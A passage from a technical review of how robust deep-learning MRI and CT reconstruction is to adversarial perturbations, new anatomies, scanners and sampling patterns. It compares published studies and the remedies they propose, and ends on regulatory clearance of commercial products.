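These networks probably produce worse images from more data because they have learned to remove the artefacts of one sampling pattern and keep correcting for them when they are absent. Antun and colleagues warn that a hospital might need hundreds of networks, one for each combination of image size, acceleration and pattern. Deep MRI did improve with more data, so the problem is not inevitable.

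### Attacking total variation as well

Antun and colleagues also gave the perturbed data to classical methods that, like total variation, assume the image is simple in some respect. The perturbations had no visible effect on these methods' reconstructions. This is good evidence that the right image could still be recovered from the data, but it doesn't show that the classical methods are stable, because each perturbation targeted a network. A fair comparison would also require searching for the perturbation that is worst for the classical method.

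Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020), in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, made that comparison. For each reconstruction method Rec, they looked for

e* = argmax ‖Rec(Ax + e) − x‖ subject to ‖e‖ ≤ η

so that every method faced the noise that was worst for it, with the same limit η on its size. This takes extra work for TV, whose output is itself the solution of an optimisation problem. The team handled it by differentiating through the steps of the algorithm that solves the problem. They trained and tested more than 25 networks.

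Their most realistic experiment used fastMRI knee images and sampled k-space along 50 radial lines, about 17% of the full data. These are the average errors on 30 images, as a percentage of the size of the true image, for adversarial noise of different sizes relative to the measurements:

| Method | No noise | 1% noise | 2.5% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 8.39 | 10.34 | 12.96 |
| U-Net | 8.18 | 8.67 | 9.84 |
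| ItNet (unrolled) | 7.08 | 7.67 | 9.20 |

At 2.5% adversarial noise, the attack raised TV's error by 4.6 percentage points and ItNet's by 2.1. The two methods performed more similarly in simulations with pictures of ellipses, which suit TV almost perfectly. TV had the smaller error without noise, 0.4% compared with ItNet's 1.5%, but the larger error at 8% adversarial noise, 20.7% compared with 19.0%.

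Genzel and colleagues also tested each method on the perturbations designed for the other. Noise designed for ItNet put false ellipses into its image, and TV reconstructed the same ellipses from the same data. The perturbation had therefore changed what the measurements depicted, and both methods reproduced the change. The networks in the earlier study failed in a worse way, because their false features did not appear when a classical method reconstructed the same data.

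Here too, losing a lesion could raise the average error only slightly. If ItNet erased a lesion of 10 × 10 pixels from a knee image of 320 × 320, and the lesion differed from its surroundings by half the image's root-mean-square brightness, the total error would rise only from 7.08% to about 7.25%, assuming the errors are independent. Genzel and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is insensitive to some visual distortions. In the example images they inspected, the attack left the centre of the knee largely unaffected but created tiny vessel-like structures in the fat around it.

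The sampling pattern also matters. With parallel lines, as in the fastMRI benchmark, relatively small perturbations caused line-shaped artefacts in the images from both TV and a network. The parallel lines covered 23% of k-space, more than the radial lines did, but the additional data did not make the reconstruction more robust.

Software that analyses an image can still fail when the reconstruction is stable. In a further experiment, a second network classified handwritten digits after reconstruction. Small perturbations made it misclassify a 9 that a person could still recognise, whether TV or a network had reconstructed the image.

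The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Antun and colleagues showed that several leading networks were unstable, but six networks are too few to support their conclusion that deep learning "typically yields unstable methods". Genzel and colleagues showed that fairly ordinary training can produce networks about as robust as total variation (TV) minimization, and they explicitly do not claim that every network is stable.

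### Noise added in training

Genzel and colleagues attribute much of their networks' robustness to jittering, the practice of adding fresh random noise to the measurements in every round of training. When they trained ItNet on handwritten digits without jittering, the error rose sharply at about 15% adversarial noise.

A network trained on noise-free data can reduce its error by using differences that real noise would hide. For example, if the scanner records x₁ + 0.99x₂, the measurements of the images (1, 0) and (0, 1) differ by only 0.01. If the training data contain noise much larger than 0.01, the network reduces its error by returning something close to the average of the two images, which is stable but shows neither image.

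According to Genzel and colleagues, the usual way of preparing MRI training data has the same fault. The reference image and the undersampled input come from the same complete scan and contain the same noise, so the input matches the reference exactly, as if there were no noise.

Jittering does not guarantee stability. Genzel and colleagues suspected that the networks in the earlier study had been trained without noise. But Antun and colleagues state that AUTOMAP's training data contained white noise, yet it was highly unstable.

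Krainovic, Soltanolkotabi and Heckel (2023), in *Learning Provably Robust Estimators for Inverse Problems via Jittering*, worked out when random noise is enough. Their measure is the worst-case error averaged over images,

R(f) = E[ max ‖f(y + e) − x‖² over all e with ‖e‖ ≤ ε ]

They considered linear methods for removing noise from complete measurements of signals in a known high-dimensional subspace. They proved that jittering with the right amount of noise then yields the method with the lowest R. That method projects the data onto the subspace and shrinks the result. If the signal has energy 1 and the noise in the subspace has energy 0.1, the best ordinary method multiplies the projection by 0.91. The best method against an additional perturbation of energy 0.1 multiplies it by 0.82, which raises the mean squared error without an attack from 0.091 to 0.100.

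With incomplete measurements, jittering is no longer optimal in general. When Krainovic and colleagues trained a U-Net on fastMRI knee scans at 4x acceleration, jittering still made it much more robust. Adversarial training, which computes a new worst-case perturbation for each training example, can do better but takes many times as much computation. Jittering also produced smoother images, which is a drawback when the sign of disease is a small detail.

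### Rotated and cut-up images

Can changes that nobody has optimised do as much damage? Jia, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of deep learning-based MRI Reconstruction to image transformations*, tested this on MoDL, an unrolled network, with fastMRI knee data. They took the zero-filled image that the network receives and rotated it by 180°, blanked out a patch, or replaced a patch with one from another image. The correct answer, in their test, was the reference image with the same transformation. They compared normal training, adversarial training, and adversarial training that also included transformed images. The NMSE values were:

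| Training | Unchanged input | Adversarial perturbation | Transformed input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.0013 | 0.4952 | 0.6824 |
| Adversarial | 0.0027 | 0.0052 | 0.1294 |
| Adversarial, with transformed images | 0.0030 | 0.0060 | 0.0205 |

For the normally trained network, random transformations were even more harmful than optimised perturbations. Adversarial training almost removed the effect of the perturbations but left an error about 25 times as large on transformed images, so robustness to perturbations did not fully extend to transformations. It also at least doubled the error on unchanged inputs.

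These numbers probably overstate the network's weakness, because some of the transformed inputs could not have come from a scanner. Suppose a scanner records only the sum of a two-pixel image. For the image (9, 1), it records 10, and the zero-filled image is (5, 5). Blanking the second pixel of the zero-filled image gives (5, 0), from which the network is expected to return (9, 0). But a scan of (9, 0) would record 9 and give the zero-filled image (4.5, 4.5). A 180° rotation avoids this problem only if the coil sensitivity maps rotate too, and Jia and colleagues do not mention whether they rotated the maps. They also tested no classical method, so their results cannot show that learned methods are especially vulnerable.

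### Newer attacks on unrolled networks and diffusion models

Later attacks have targeted particular parts of the image. *Adversarial Robustness of MR Image Reconstruction under Realistic Perturbations* (2022) describes attacks on a U-Net and the E2E-VarNet that use rotations, or noise about as strong as a scanner's thermal noise, to maximize the error within a chosen region.

Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026), in *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, tried to make the same two types of network draw a short white line in the middle of the image. With F as the network and z as the k-space data, their software looked for a perturbation δ that minimises

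mean of (F(z + δ) − target)² on the line + mean of (F(z + δ) − F(z))² elsewhere

with no entry of δ larger than 10⁻⁶. The perturbations changed the zero-filled images by only 1–2% on average, but the reconstructions changed by 17–76% for the U-Net and 10–42% for the E2E-VarNet, depending on the dataset. These are far larger effects than those in Genzel and colleagues' knee experiment. The studies differ in several ways that might explain this, including the number of coils and the training: Buğday and colleagues used ready-made networks, while Genzel and colleagues trained their own with added noise.

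It is less clear how often the intended line appeared. Buğday and colleagues regard the attack as successful because the minimised quantity was almost always around 10⁻⁸ or less. But the pixel values seem to be only around 10⁻⁴, since a perturbation of at most 10⁻⁶ changed them by about 1%. The square of 10⁻⁴ is already 10⁻⁸, so a minimised quantity of that size may not show that the line appeared. Their example images show false folds in the brain and altered knee joints, but these are examples of successful attacks. They also write that hallucinations can "easily arise in practice purely as a result of noise", although their experiments used optimised perturbations, not random noise.

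Heckel and colleagues found no conclusive evidence in 2024 that learned methods are more sensitive to worst-case perturbations than classical ones. *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing* (2021) reports that classical methods are vulnerable too. Buğday and colleagues still see no consensus in 2026, though they did not test attacks on TV themselves. But the disagreement has narrowed. Harmful perturbations clearly exist for many networks in common use, and some networks withstand them as well as TV does, at least in average error. Whether the same holds for small diagnostic details remains open.

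In *Adversarial Generalization of Unfolding (Model-based) Networks*, Kouni (2025) proved an upper bound for one design of unrolled network on the gap between its error on training data and on new data, both under attack. The bound grows roughly like √(N L log(1 + ε)), where L is the number of layers, N the size of a transform that the network learns, and ε the size of the attack. Because it limits only the gap, a network that fails equally on training and new data satisfies it. The bound also covers only attacks that take a single step along the gradient, which may be weaker than attacks found by repeated search. *On The Role of K-Space Acquisition in MRI Reconstruction Domain-Generalization* (2025) describes another approach, which trains networks against worst-case errors in the sampling pattern instead of in the measured values.

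Diffusion models are also vulnerable. In *On Instabilities of Unsupervised Denoising Diffusion Models in Magnetic Resonance Imaging Reconstruction*, Han et al. (2024) used worst-case noise in k-space to produce false grey matter that people would find hard to detect. *Outlier-robust Diffusion Posterior Sampling for Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2026) proves that a common diffusion method is stable, in the sense that measurement errors shift the distribution of reconstructed images by an amount that scales with the size of the errors. That shift can still be large enough to matter, so the proof is compatible with the false grey matter. This kind of stability also gives little protection against outliers, a few measurements with very large errors, which the paper warns can drive the result far from the correct distribution.

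*Measurement-Consistent Langevin Corrector for Stabilizing Latent Diffusion Inverse Problem Solvers* (2026) uses "instability" differently for these models, to mean steps towards the measurements that push the image away from anything plausible under the model. Instability in this sense can occur without any attack.

### How often the failures occur

A worst-case search can prove that a harmful perturbation exists, but it doesn't estimate how often a scanner would produce one. Random noise is very unlikely to resemble a particular perturbation. The data in Genzel and colleagues' knee experiment consist of 17,178 complex numbers, and random noise spreads over all of them, so its component along any one direction is typically 1/√17,178, or about 1/131, of its total size. A network can have many harmful directions, which makes the practical difference between random noise and worst-case perturbations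 smaller, but still large. In the ellipse simulations, 8% random noise gave errors of 5.5% for TV and 2.5% for ItNet, while worst-case perturbations gave errors of about 20% for both.

Gottschling and colleagues tested Deep MRI with 100 random noise patterns, reconstructed an image with each, and picked out by eye the one with the largest artefact. They repeated this with 20 new patterns and then with a single one. An artefact that appears in 1% of draws has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 draws, an 18% chance in 20 and a 1% chance in a single draw. They report a false dark area in all three cases, so the artefact was probably not rare for this network, image and noise level. The share of the 100 patterns that caused it would be more informative than the worst example.

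Antun and colleagues point out that, besides scanner noise, patient movement, anatomical differences and faulty equipment change the data, and that these changes are not random in the way thermal noise is. One of them could be close to a harmful perturbation. It would not have to match exactly, because the artefact remained when they added random noise a quarter of the size of a harmful perturbation for Deep MRI. They accept that the probability of such a change would be difficult to estimate, and that large statistical tests might show these artefacts to be infrequent.

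Even a reliable estimate for noise and movement would not cover unfamiliar anatomy. As the earlier proofs show, a very stable method can still hallucinate. How often it does depends on which details patients have and how strongly those details affect the measurements, so finding the rate requires tests on different anatomies and diseases.

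## Experiments on new anatomies, scanners and scan settings

In *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing*, Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel compared four methods at 4x acceleration to test whether networks lose more performance than other methods when the scans change. Two of the methods, a U-Net and the E2E-VarNet, are networks trained on fastMRI scans. The third, ConvDecoder, is an untrained network. The fourth is ℓ1 minimisation, a classical method that resembles total variation but favours images that a few wavelets can describe. ConvDecoder and ℓ1 minimisation don't learn from a training set, but someone still has to tune their settings, such as the weight λ, on example scans.

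The team changed the scans in three ways. They applied methods trained or tuned on fastMRI knees to 18 knee scans from Stanford, whose slices are 0.6 mm thick instead of 3 mm and therefore noisier. They tested methods trained or tuned on knees on brains, and vice versa. They also built a set of difficult images by reconstructing 995 knee slices with a fifth network and keeping the 100 with the lowest SSIM. In all three cases, the four methods lost a similar amount of SSIM, and the best method usually stayed the best.

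Surprisingly, methods with no training data lost as much SSIM on the Stanford knees as trained ones. Darestani and colleagues attribute the untrained methods' loss to tuning, since a λ that suits fastMRI may not suit Stanford, but tuning seems to have too small an effect to explain it. Lin and Heckel (2024), in *Robustness of Deep Learning for Accelerated MRI*, ran ℓ1 minimisation on two kinds of fastMRI knee scan. Using the wrong one of two λ values lowered SSIM by 0.004 on one kind and 0.007 on the other, whereas SSIM differed by 0.18 between the two kinds even with the better λ for each. Some scans are harder to reconstruct, or have noisier reference images, which no method can match. This may be the main reason all four methods lost SSIM on the Stanford knees. The swap of knees and brains is less open to this objection, because it appears to compare scores for the same images after each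 kind of training.

A new dataset can also be easier to reconstruct than the original one. In *Open World MRI Reconstruction with Bias-Calibrated Adaptation* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), an unrolled network, MoDL, trained on knees averaged 31.7 dB on knees and 32.5 dB on brains. Zero-filled images also scored higher on brains, at 23.7 dB compared with 19.8 dB on knees, which suggests that the brain scans were easier. Measuring the harm from a shift therefore requires a second network of the same design, trained on the new kind of scan. The gap between the two networks on the new scans is the part of the loss that better training could have avoided.

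The equal losses also depended on the team enlarging the Stanford data before running the E2E-VarNet on them. The network works directly on k-space, and the Stanford k-space has different dimensions from fastMRI's. Without an adjustment, the network was particularly sensitive to this difference. A hospital would have to know to make the same adjustment.

### A network that did worse than zero-filling

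Nagler, Zach and Pock (2026), in *Product-of-Gaussian-Mixture Diffusion Models for Joint Nonlinear MRI Reconstruction*, evaluated Deep J-Sense, an unrolled network that alternates between estimating the image and the coil sensitivities. They trained it on knee scans without fat suppression and tested it on knee scans with fat suppression. Its average PSNR fell from 34.5 to 11.3 dB, below the 26.3 dB average for zero-filling on the same scans.

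The SSIM values below also cover two changes of sampling pattern. In the first, the recorded lines ran in the other direction across k-space. In the second, they ran radially through its centre, at 11x acceleration instead of 4x.

| Method | Training conditions | Fat suppression | Lines in other direction | Radial lines, 11x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-filling | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Total variation | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
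| E2E-VarNet | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Deep J-Sense | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Small diffusion model | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.87 |

Deep J-Sense failed on the new contrast but performed adequately on both new patterns. The E2E-VarNet still outperformed TV on fat-suppressed knees but did worse than zero-filling when only the pattern changed. A network can therefore be robust to one shift and useless under another, so the table doesn't support a general verdict on learned methods.

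Training data probably explain much of the difference between this result and the similar losses that Darestani and colleagues found. The fastMRI knee set contains both contrasts, whereas Nagler and colleagues trained Deep J-Sense on only one. When they retrained it on both, its average on fat-suppressed knees rose to 31.3 dB. The new training set had 4,865 slices, slightly fewer than the 5,324 in the old one, so the improvement came from the second contrast, not from more data. They used ready-made weights for the E2E-VarNet. If those weights came from the full fastMRI knee set, that network's training data already included fat-suppressed images.

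Nagler and colleagues also tuned TV, the classical method, separately for each sampling pattern, while the 2021 comparison kept the settings from the original data. Separate tuning would have helped TV maintain its performance, but it is unlikely to be the main reason, given how little λ mattered for Lin and Heckel's knee data.

The design of Deep J-Sense may have made the failure worse. The network repeats its learned steps six times, each time starting from the previous output, so errors on an unfamiliar image could grow with each round. Steps that enforce data consistency should prevent this, but Nagler and colleagues allowed only three iterations for each step and suspect that this was too few. Some reconstructions of fat-suppressed knees looked plausible, while others had severe artefacts, mostly where the data were very noisy.

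### Noise texture in CT

CT allows a cleaner experiment, because software can compute images with different settings from one scan. In *Performance of a Deep Learning-Based CT Image Denoising Method*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2022) trained a network to remove noise from low-dose images and varied one setting at a time. The error rose when training and test images differed in reconstruction kernel, but did not rise significantly when they differed in slice thickness.

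A reconstruction kernel in CT is a filter that software applies to the projections before combining them into an image. It is unrelated to the kernel size in the earlier proofs. A sharp kernel strengthens high spatial frequencies, which brings out fine detail and gives the noise a fine grain. A smooth kernel weakens them and leaves coarser, blotchier noise. Slice thickness changes the amount of noise but hardly affects its texture within the slice. Networks trained on smooth-kernel images left high-frequency noise in sharp-kernel images, and Zeng and colleagues suggest that the training images contained too little of this noise for the networks to learn to remove it.

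A simple linear denoiser shows why the texture of noise could matter more than its amount. At each frequency, the best linear denoiser multiplies the data by S/(S + N), where S is the energy of the signal and N is the energy of the noise. If S is 1 and N is 0.1 at some high frequency in the training images, the denoiser learns to multiply by 0.91 there. If a sharp kernel then raises N to 4, the best factor is 0.2, and the learned factor gives a squared error of 3.3 when 0.8 was possible. If thicker slices halve the noise energy instead, the learned factor gives an error within 4% of the best possible.

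If this account is right, a hospital could check whether a network suits its scans before using it by comparing the noise spectrum of its own images with that of the training images. Zeng and colleagues tested one network architecture and proposed the link as a possibility. They also found that faint test lesions were easier to detect after denoising, even when the kernels did not match, so the network was still useful for this task despite its higher average error.

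### Public images that make the task too easy

Sometimes the data used to compute test scores already differ from raw scanner data. In *Implicit Data Crimes*, Shimron, Tamir and colleagues (2022) measured how much the scores improve when k-space is computed from processed public images instead of acquired by a scanner. They tested compressed sensing, dictionary learning and a neural network on data with two common kinds of hidden processing, zero-padding and JPEG compression. Errors fell for all three methods as the processing increased, in some cases by 25 to 48%.

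Scanner software often zero-pads k-space to produce a larger image, surrounding the recorded data with zeros before applying the Fourier transform. Suppose an image has 320 lines of k-space, and only the middle 160 came from a scanner. A researcher simulates 4x acceleration by the fastMRI rule for knees, which keeps 80 lines: the central 26 and 54 others at random. On average, about 25 of those 54 fall among the 160 recorded lines, so the researcher keeps about 51 of the 160, an acceleration of only about 3.2x. The missing outer lines are all zero, so zero-filling reconstructs them perfectly.

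JPEG compression removes fine detail and noise, the hardest parts of an image to recover, from both the input and the reference. A network developed on compressed images first processes raw data in the hospital, so its published error is an estimate for a task that does not arise in real scanning.

### More varied training data

The retraining of Deep J-Sense suggests that training on as many kinds of scan as possible would help. A single λ for ℓ1 minimisation has to compromise between contrasts, but Lin and Heckel found no such compromise in networks trained on pairs of scan types (knees and brains, two contrasts, two field strengths). One network trained on both types did as well on each as a separate network trained only on that type, even when one type had about ten times as many images as the other.

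They then trained on 13 datasets with a total of 413,000 slices and tested on four others. The scores below are for the E2E-VarNet and use LPIPS, which compares features that a pretrained network extracts from the two images. Lower scores are better. LPIPS agrees with radiologists' ratings better than SSIM does. The second column gives the better score of two networks, one trained on fastMRI knees and one on fastMRI brains. The last column gives the share of the avoidable loss that varied training removed.

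| Test data | fastMRI only | 13 datasets | Trained on the test data's own source | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-359, brains from the side | 0.251 | 0.173 | 0.161 | 87% |
| Stanford 2D, various anatomies | 0.241 | 0.228 | 0.226 | 87% |
| NYU knees | 0.201 | 0.198 | 0.193 | 38% |
| M4Raw, brains at 0.3 tesla | 0.273 | 0.269 | 0.219 | 7% |

The improvement varied widely between datasets. It was largest on CC-359, but the 13 training datasets included slices from the same collection of 67 people, viewed from above and from the front. That test therefore measured performance on a new view of familiar data from a familiar scanner. The network improved very little on M4Raw, even though the training data included other contrasts from the same 0.3-tesla scanner. Training on images from a scanner apparently does not prepare the network for a new contrast on that scanner.

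Before scoring, Lin and Heckel also adjusted the size of k-space, as the 2021 team had done, and gave each reconstruction the same mean and variance as its reference image. They argue that radiologists change brightness and contrast anyway. That is reasonable for viewing, but a real accelerated scan has no reference to match, and software that measures pixel values would receive the wrong ones.

Arguello and colleagues tested transfer between fastMRI and MosaicMRI in both directions at 8x acceleration. On MosaicMRI knees, an E2E-VarNet trained on fastMRI reached 33.0 dB, about five below the 38.1 dB of a network trained on all of MosaicMRI. fastMRI also contains knees and comes from scanners by the same manufacturer, so neither anatomy nor manufacturer explains the difference. On fastMRI, a network trained only on MosaicMRI knees reached 33.1 dB, compared with 35.9 dB for one trained on all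 MosaicMRI anatomies and 36.9 dB for one trained on fastMRI itself. Adding spines, shoulders and hips to the training data therefore closed about three quarters of the gap to the fastMRI-trained network.

The full MosaicMRI training set is also far larger than its knee subset, so these figures do not separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. Arguello and colleagues held quantity fixed at 541 training slices and tested on fat-suppressed knees. Training on slices of fat-suppressed knees gave 33.4 dB, a random mixture of anatomies gave 33.0 dB, and slices that a visual similarity model picked as most like the target gave 33.8 dB. For shoulders, the random mixture did slightly better than shoulder slices, and the slices picked for similarity again did best. Variety by itself seems to do little. A large mixed collection helps because it is likely to contain images that resemble the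 new ones, whatever their labels. Lin and Heckel reached much the same view after finding that performance correlated with how similar test images were to their nearest training images.

If that is right, the remedy should be weakest where nothing in the collection resembles the new scans. Results on the small 0.55-tesla part of MosaicMRI fit this. Training on all the 1.5-tesla data instead of a tenth of it raised the E2E-VarNet's average there only from 28.8 to 29.6 dB. The same network averaged 38.6 dB on ordinary MosaicMRI scans. Nobody trained a network on 0.55-tesla scans, so it is unclear how much of the nine-decibel difference is avoidable and how much is due to noise. A vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, scored 2.0 dB below the E2E-VarNet on ordinary scans but 0.6 dB above it at 0.55 tesla. With only 54 low-field scans from eight patients,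 this reversal may be chance, but it is a reason not to assume that the best method on ordinary scans will also be best on other kinds.

Disease is the shift that matters most to patients, and here the result is encouraging. Lin and Heckel trained networks on 4,500 brain images without any marked abnormality, and others on the same images plus 2,500 with abnormalities. Within small lesions (at most 1% of the image), both versions of the E2E-VarNet had an average SSIM of about 0.948. They think this is probably because the networks learn local patterns, and a lesion consists of edges and textures that also occur in healthy tissue. For the worst-reconstructed lesions, though, the two versions often differed in quality, and neither was consistently better. The experiment used common findings in a public dataset, so it does not show how well the networks would reconstruct a rare lesion that leaves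 only a faint trace in the measurements.

Training for too long can also make a network worse on new anatomies. When Lin and Heckel trained a U-Net on one brain contrast, its score on brains rose slowly through all 60 passes over the data, but its score on knees began to fall after about 15. A developer who watched only the brain score would have missed this decline and kept training. Lin and Heckel recommend stopping once improvement becomes marginal.

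### Varied sampling patterns

Training on varied data also helps with new scan settings, but only partly. Lin and Heckel trained one U-Net on knee scans at 2x, 4x, 8x and 16x acceleration, and compared it with a separate U-Net for each setting. At those four settings, the shared network's SSIM was at most 0.001 lower than that of the separate networks. At 3x, which was not in the training data for any of these networks, the shared network scored 0.912 and the best separate network scored 0.906, while a network trained at 3x scored 0.921. Varied training therefore closed 40% of the gap between the best separate network and the one trained at 3x. This is an easy case, since 3x lies between two settings in the shared network's training data.

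*On The Role of K-Space Acquisition in MRI Reconstruction Domain-Generalization* (2025), which trains networks to tolerate errors in the sampling pattern, extends the idea from the number of lines to their position. Training can also optimize the pattern together with the network. A learned pattern could reduce ambiguity for new anatomies if it records the frequencies in which they differ. But the pattern is learned from the training images, so there is no particular reason to expect it to suit a body part that was not among them.

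A diffusion model avoids the problem because its training doesn't involve the sampling pattern. In a single-coil simulation by Nagler and colleagues, a large diffusion model scored between 33.1 and 34.1 dB on four sampling patterns. A U-Net trained for one of them scored 30.7 dB on that pattern and between 23.7 and 28.4 dB on the other three. The simulation computed k-space from finished images, a practice Shimron and colleagues warn about, so the absolute scores are probably too high. However, the U-Net's scores vary so much more across patterns than the diffusion model's that the contrast still holds.

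### Adapting to one scan

A hospital with unusual scans could also fine-tune a network on its own data. When Lin and Heckel fine-tuned their networks trained on 13 datasets, each one improved on the dataset used for fine-tuning but got worse on all the others. That may be acceptable for a clinic with one scanner and one protocol, but it gives up the robustness that the varied training provided.

Per-scan adaptation avoids this by starting afresh for each scan. Darestani, Liu and Heckel (2022) proposed one such method, test-time training, in *Test-Time Training Can Close the Natural Distribution Shift Performance Gap*. It adjusts the network's weights until the reconstruction agrees better with the scan's own measurements, and it needs no reference image. They report that the method essentially closed the performance gap for four natural shifts. Its drawback is the added computation, because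 each scan requires its own round of training.

Liu and colleagues adjust far less. Their method, BiasRecon, starts from a diffusion model trained on knees and changes fewer than 100 numbers. At several points in the network, one number scales the low-frequency content of the internal signals and another the high-frequency content, with 1 meaning no change. They chose these controls after finding that the low-frequency signals in the deeper layers differed between anatomies, while those for edges and texture looked much the same. To set the numbers, the software splits the recorded k-space positions into two groups, Λ and Γ. It reconstructs an image from Λ and looks for the setting δ that minimises

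‖y_Γ − A_Γ f(δ; Λ)‖²

where f is the reconstruction and y_Γ the measurements it has not used. A second procedure estimates how strongly to weight the measurements against the prior.

Compared with DDS, a diffusion method without adaptation, BiasRecon gained 0.1 dB on knees, 1.2 on brains, 2.1 on Stanford knees and 1.6 on hearts, all at 8x acceleration. Liu and colleagues did not train a diffusion model on brains or hearts, so the remaining gap to such a model is unknown. In another change of ranking in their results, ConvDecoder, which uses no training data, lost to MoDL by 1.7 dB on knees but beat it by the same margin on hearts.

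Both forms of adaptation can use only errors that show up in the recorded data. The two-pixel network that returns half the sum twice always fits its single measurement exactly, so test-time training would not change it, and there is no second measurement to hold back for a check. A real scan has thousands of measurements, and the same weights produce both the recorded and the missing parts of k-space, so a correction that improves the recorded part will often improve the missing part too. Adaptation is therefore reasonable to try when the noise level or texture is wrong, since those errors affect all of k-space, but it does not help with a detail in the null space.

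### One coil at a time

In *UEPS*, Zhou, Shang and colleagues (2026) looked for the component that fails under distribution shift. They suspected the coil sensitivity maps, which unrolled networks use to merge the coil images into one before cleaning it up, and then to distribute the correction back to the coils. To isolate the maps, they took scans with no missing data and merged the coil images using maps estimated by the E2E-VarNet. On brain scans like those in training, the merged images had a PSNR of 44.3 dB. On ten other test sets, which differed in anatomy, view, contrast, manufacturer, field strength or coils, the average was 38.2 dB. With maps from BART, a toolbox of classical methods, the PSNR fell less, from 45.0 to 41.7 dB.

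An example with one pixel and two coils shows how wrong sensitivity maps cause errors. Suppose the pixel's true brightness is 10 and the coil sensitivities are 0.8 and 0.6, so the coils record 8 and 6. Merging these with the correct maps gives 0.8 × 8 + 0.6 × 6 = 10. If the network swaps the maps, merging gives 0.6 × 8 + 0.8 × 6 = 9.6, and distributing this back to the coils gives 5.8 and 7.7 instead of 8 and 6. An unrolled network merges and distributes in every round, so the error can enter the image each time.

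Zhou and colleagues removed the maps. In their design, the network cleans up each coil's image separately, and the software combines the images only at the end, by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. In the example, this gives √(8² + 6²) = 10. The drawbacks are that the network doesn't use what the coils have in common and has to run once per coil, which means 15 times for a fastMRI knee. The full UEPS model saves some of that time by working at low resolution in the early rounds and concentrating on the direction in which aliasing occurs.

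The change made no difference on familiar brain scans, which averaged 41.9 dB either way, but it raised the average on the ten unfamiliar sets from 35.3 to 37.5 dB. This is some of the best evidence for a specific cause, because the comparison changed only one component and the separate test with complete data had pointed to the same component. The same cause may explain part of the Deep J-Sense failure, since that network also estimates its maps with a learned step.

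### What the home score missed

The table compares versions of a method with and without each remedy. All values are PSNR in decibels unless the row gives another score.

| Remedy and source | Familiar scans, without → with | Shifted scans, without → with | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second contrast in training (Nagler and colleagues) | 34.45 → 34.49 | 11.31 → 31.34 | Fat suppression |
| 13 training datasets (Lin and Heckel), LPIPS, lower is better | 0.206 → 0.206 | 0.251 → 0.173 | Brains from the side |
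| 13 training datasets (Lin and Heckel), LPIPS, lower is better | 0.206 → 0.206 | 0.273 → 0.269 | 0.3 tesla, new contrast |
| All anatomies, not only knees (Arguello and colleagues) | 37.95 → 38.09 | 33.13 → 35.89 | MosaicMRI to fastMRI |
| Four accelerations, not only 2x (Lin and Heckel), SSIM | 0.945 → 0.944 | 0.906 → 0.912 | 3x acceleration |
| Adaptation to each scan (Liu and colleagues) | 31.64 → 31.76 | 32.46 → 33.65 | Knees to brains |
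| Separate coils (Zhou and colleagues) | 41.93 → 41.90 | 35.33 → 37.54 | Average of ten datasets |

The two versions in each row perform almost identically on familiar scans, even the two versions of Deep J-Sense, which differ by 20 dB on fat-suppressed knees. The usual test score is an optimistic estimate of performance on other kinds of scans, and for these pairs it also gives a developer almost no information about which version is safer.

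Testing on shifted scans covers only the shifts that someone thought of and had data for, and a model that passes on each shift separately may still fail when they are combined. After retraining on both contrasts, Deep J-Sense averaged 31.3 dB on fat-suppressed knees, and 34.4 dB on ordinary knees when the lines ran in the other direction. Anyone who tested the two changes separately would have approved it, but on fat-suppressed knees with lines in the other direction it averaged 16.1 dB, more than 10 dB below zero-filling. If anatomy, contrast, scanner, sampling pattern, noise and disease could each take just two values, there would be 64 combinations to test.

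Researchers also exclude some scans. Arguello and colleagues removed those with severe motion or severe magnetic field distortion, which metal can cause, because these would hinder later analysis. Hospitals still have to scan such patients. Like the fastMRI protocol, nearly all these experiments only simulate the fast scan.

Mean scores can hide a severe failure on a single scan. On fat-suppressed knees, the retrained Deep J-Sense beats zero-filling by 5 dB in mean PSNR, but its mean NMSE is almost twice as high (0.129 compared with 0.071). The two averages disagree because PSNR is logarithmic, so a huge error affects it less than it affects NMSE. If just one of the 69 test scans had an NMSE of about 7, that would be enough to explain the discrepancy (an entirely black image would have an NMSE of 1).

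There is little direct evidence on how well these methods reconstruct small details. Darestani and colleagues measured the error within marked abnormalities on 22 fastMRI knee images, and the four methods ranked in the same order as they did for overall quality. This suggests that overall quality is a reasonable guide for choosing between methods, but the images came from the dataset used for training. None of these scores measures how often a network invents or erases a lesion on an unfamiliar dataset.

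## Studies of reconstruction software in clinical use

Scanner manufacturers sell learned reconstruction, and hospitals use it on patients. GE offers Deep Learning Image Reconstruction for CT. For MRI, Canon offers the Advanced Intelligent Clear-IQ Engine and the newer Precise IQ Engine, which also increases resolution. Siemens Healthineers offers Deep Resolve, a family of tools that it says are used daily worldwide.

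Most of the hospital studies below concern Deep Resolve Boost, a member of that family. *Multidisciplinary, Clinical Assessment of Accelerated Deep-Learning MRI Protocols* (Ruff, Hauser and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an unrolled network, like the E2E-VarNet. Deep Resolve Boost was trained on more than 25,000 slices from complete scans of volunteers.

### What a regulator asked for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared GE's CT product in April 2019 under its 510(k) procedure, in which it assesses whether a new device is as safe and effective as one already on the market. As the comparison, GE chose its own earlier software, ASiR-V, which uses a statistical model of the scanner instead of a neural network. Innolitics' *Deep Learning Image Reconstruction* (2019) reproduces the public summary of the clearance, which describes two kinds of evidence.

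The first was a set of bench tests on phantoms, test objects of known composition. GE's engineers reconstructed the same raw data with both programs, so any difference came from the software. They compared the noise, the sharpness of a thin tungsten wire in water, the streaks around dense objects, and how well a computer model could detect faint targets. But phantoms are much simpler than patients. A network could keep a wire sharp and still remove a faint lesion from a liver, because the wire stands out far more from its surroundings.

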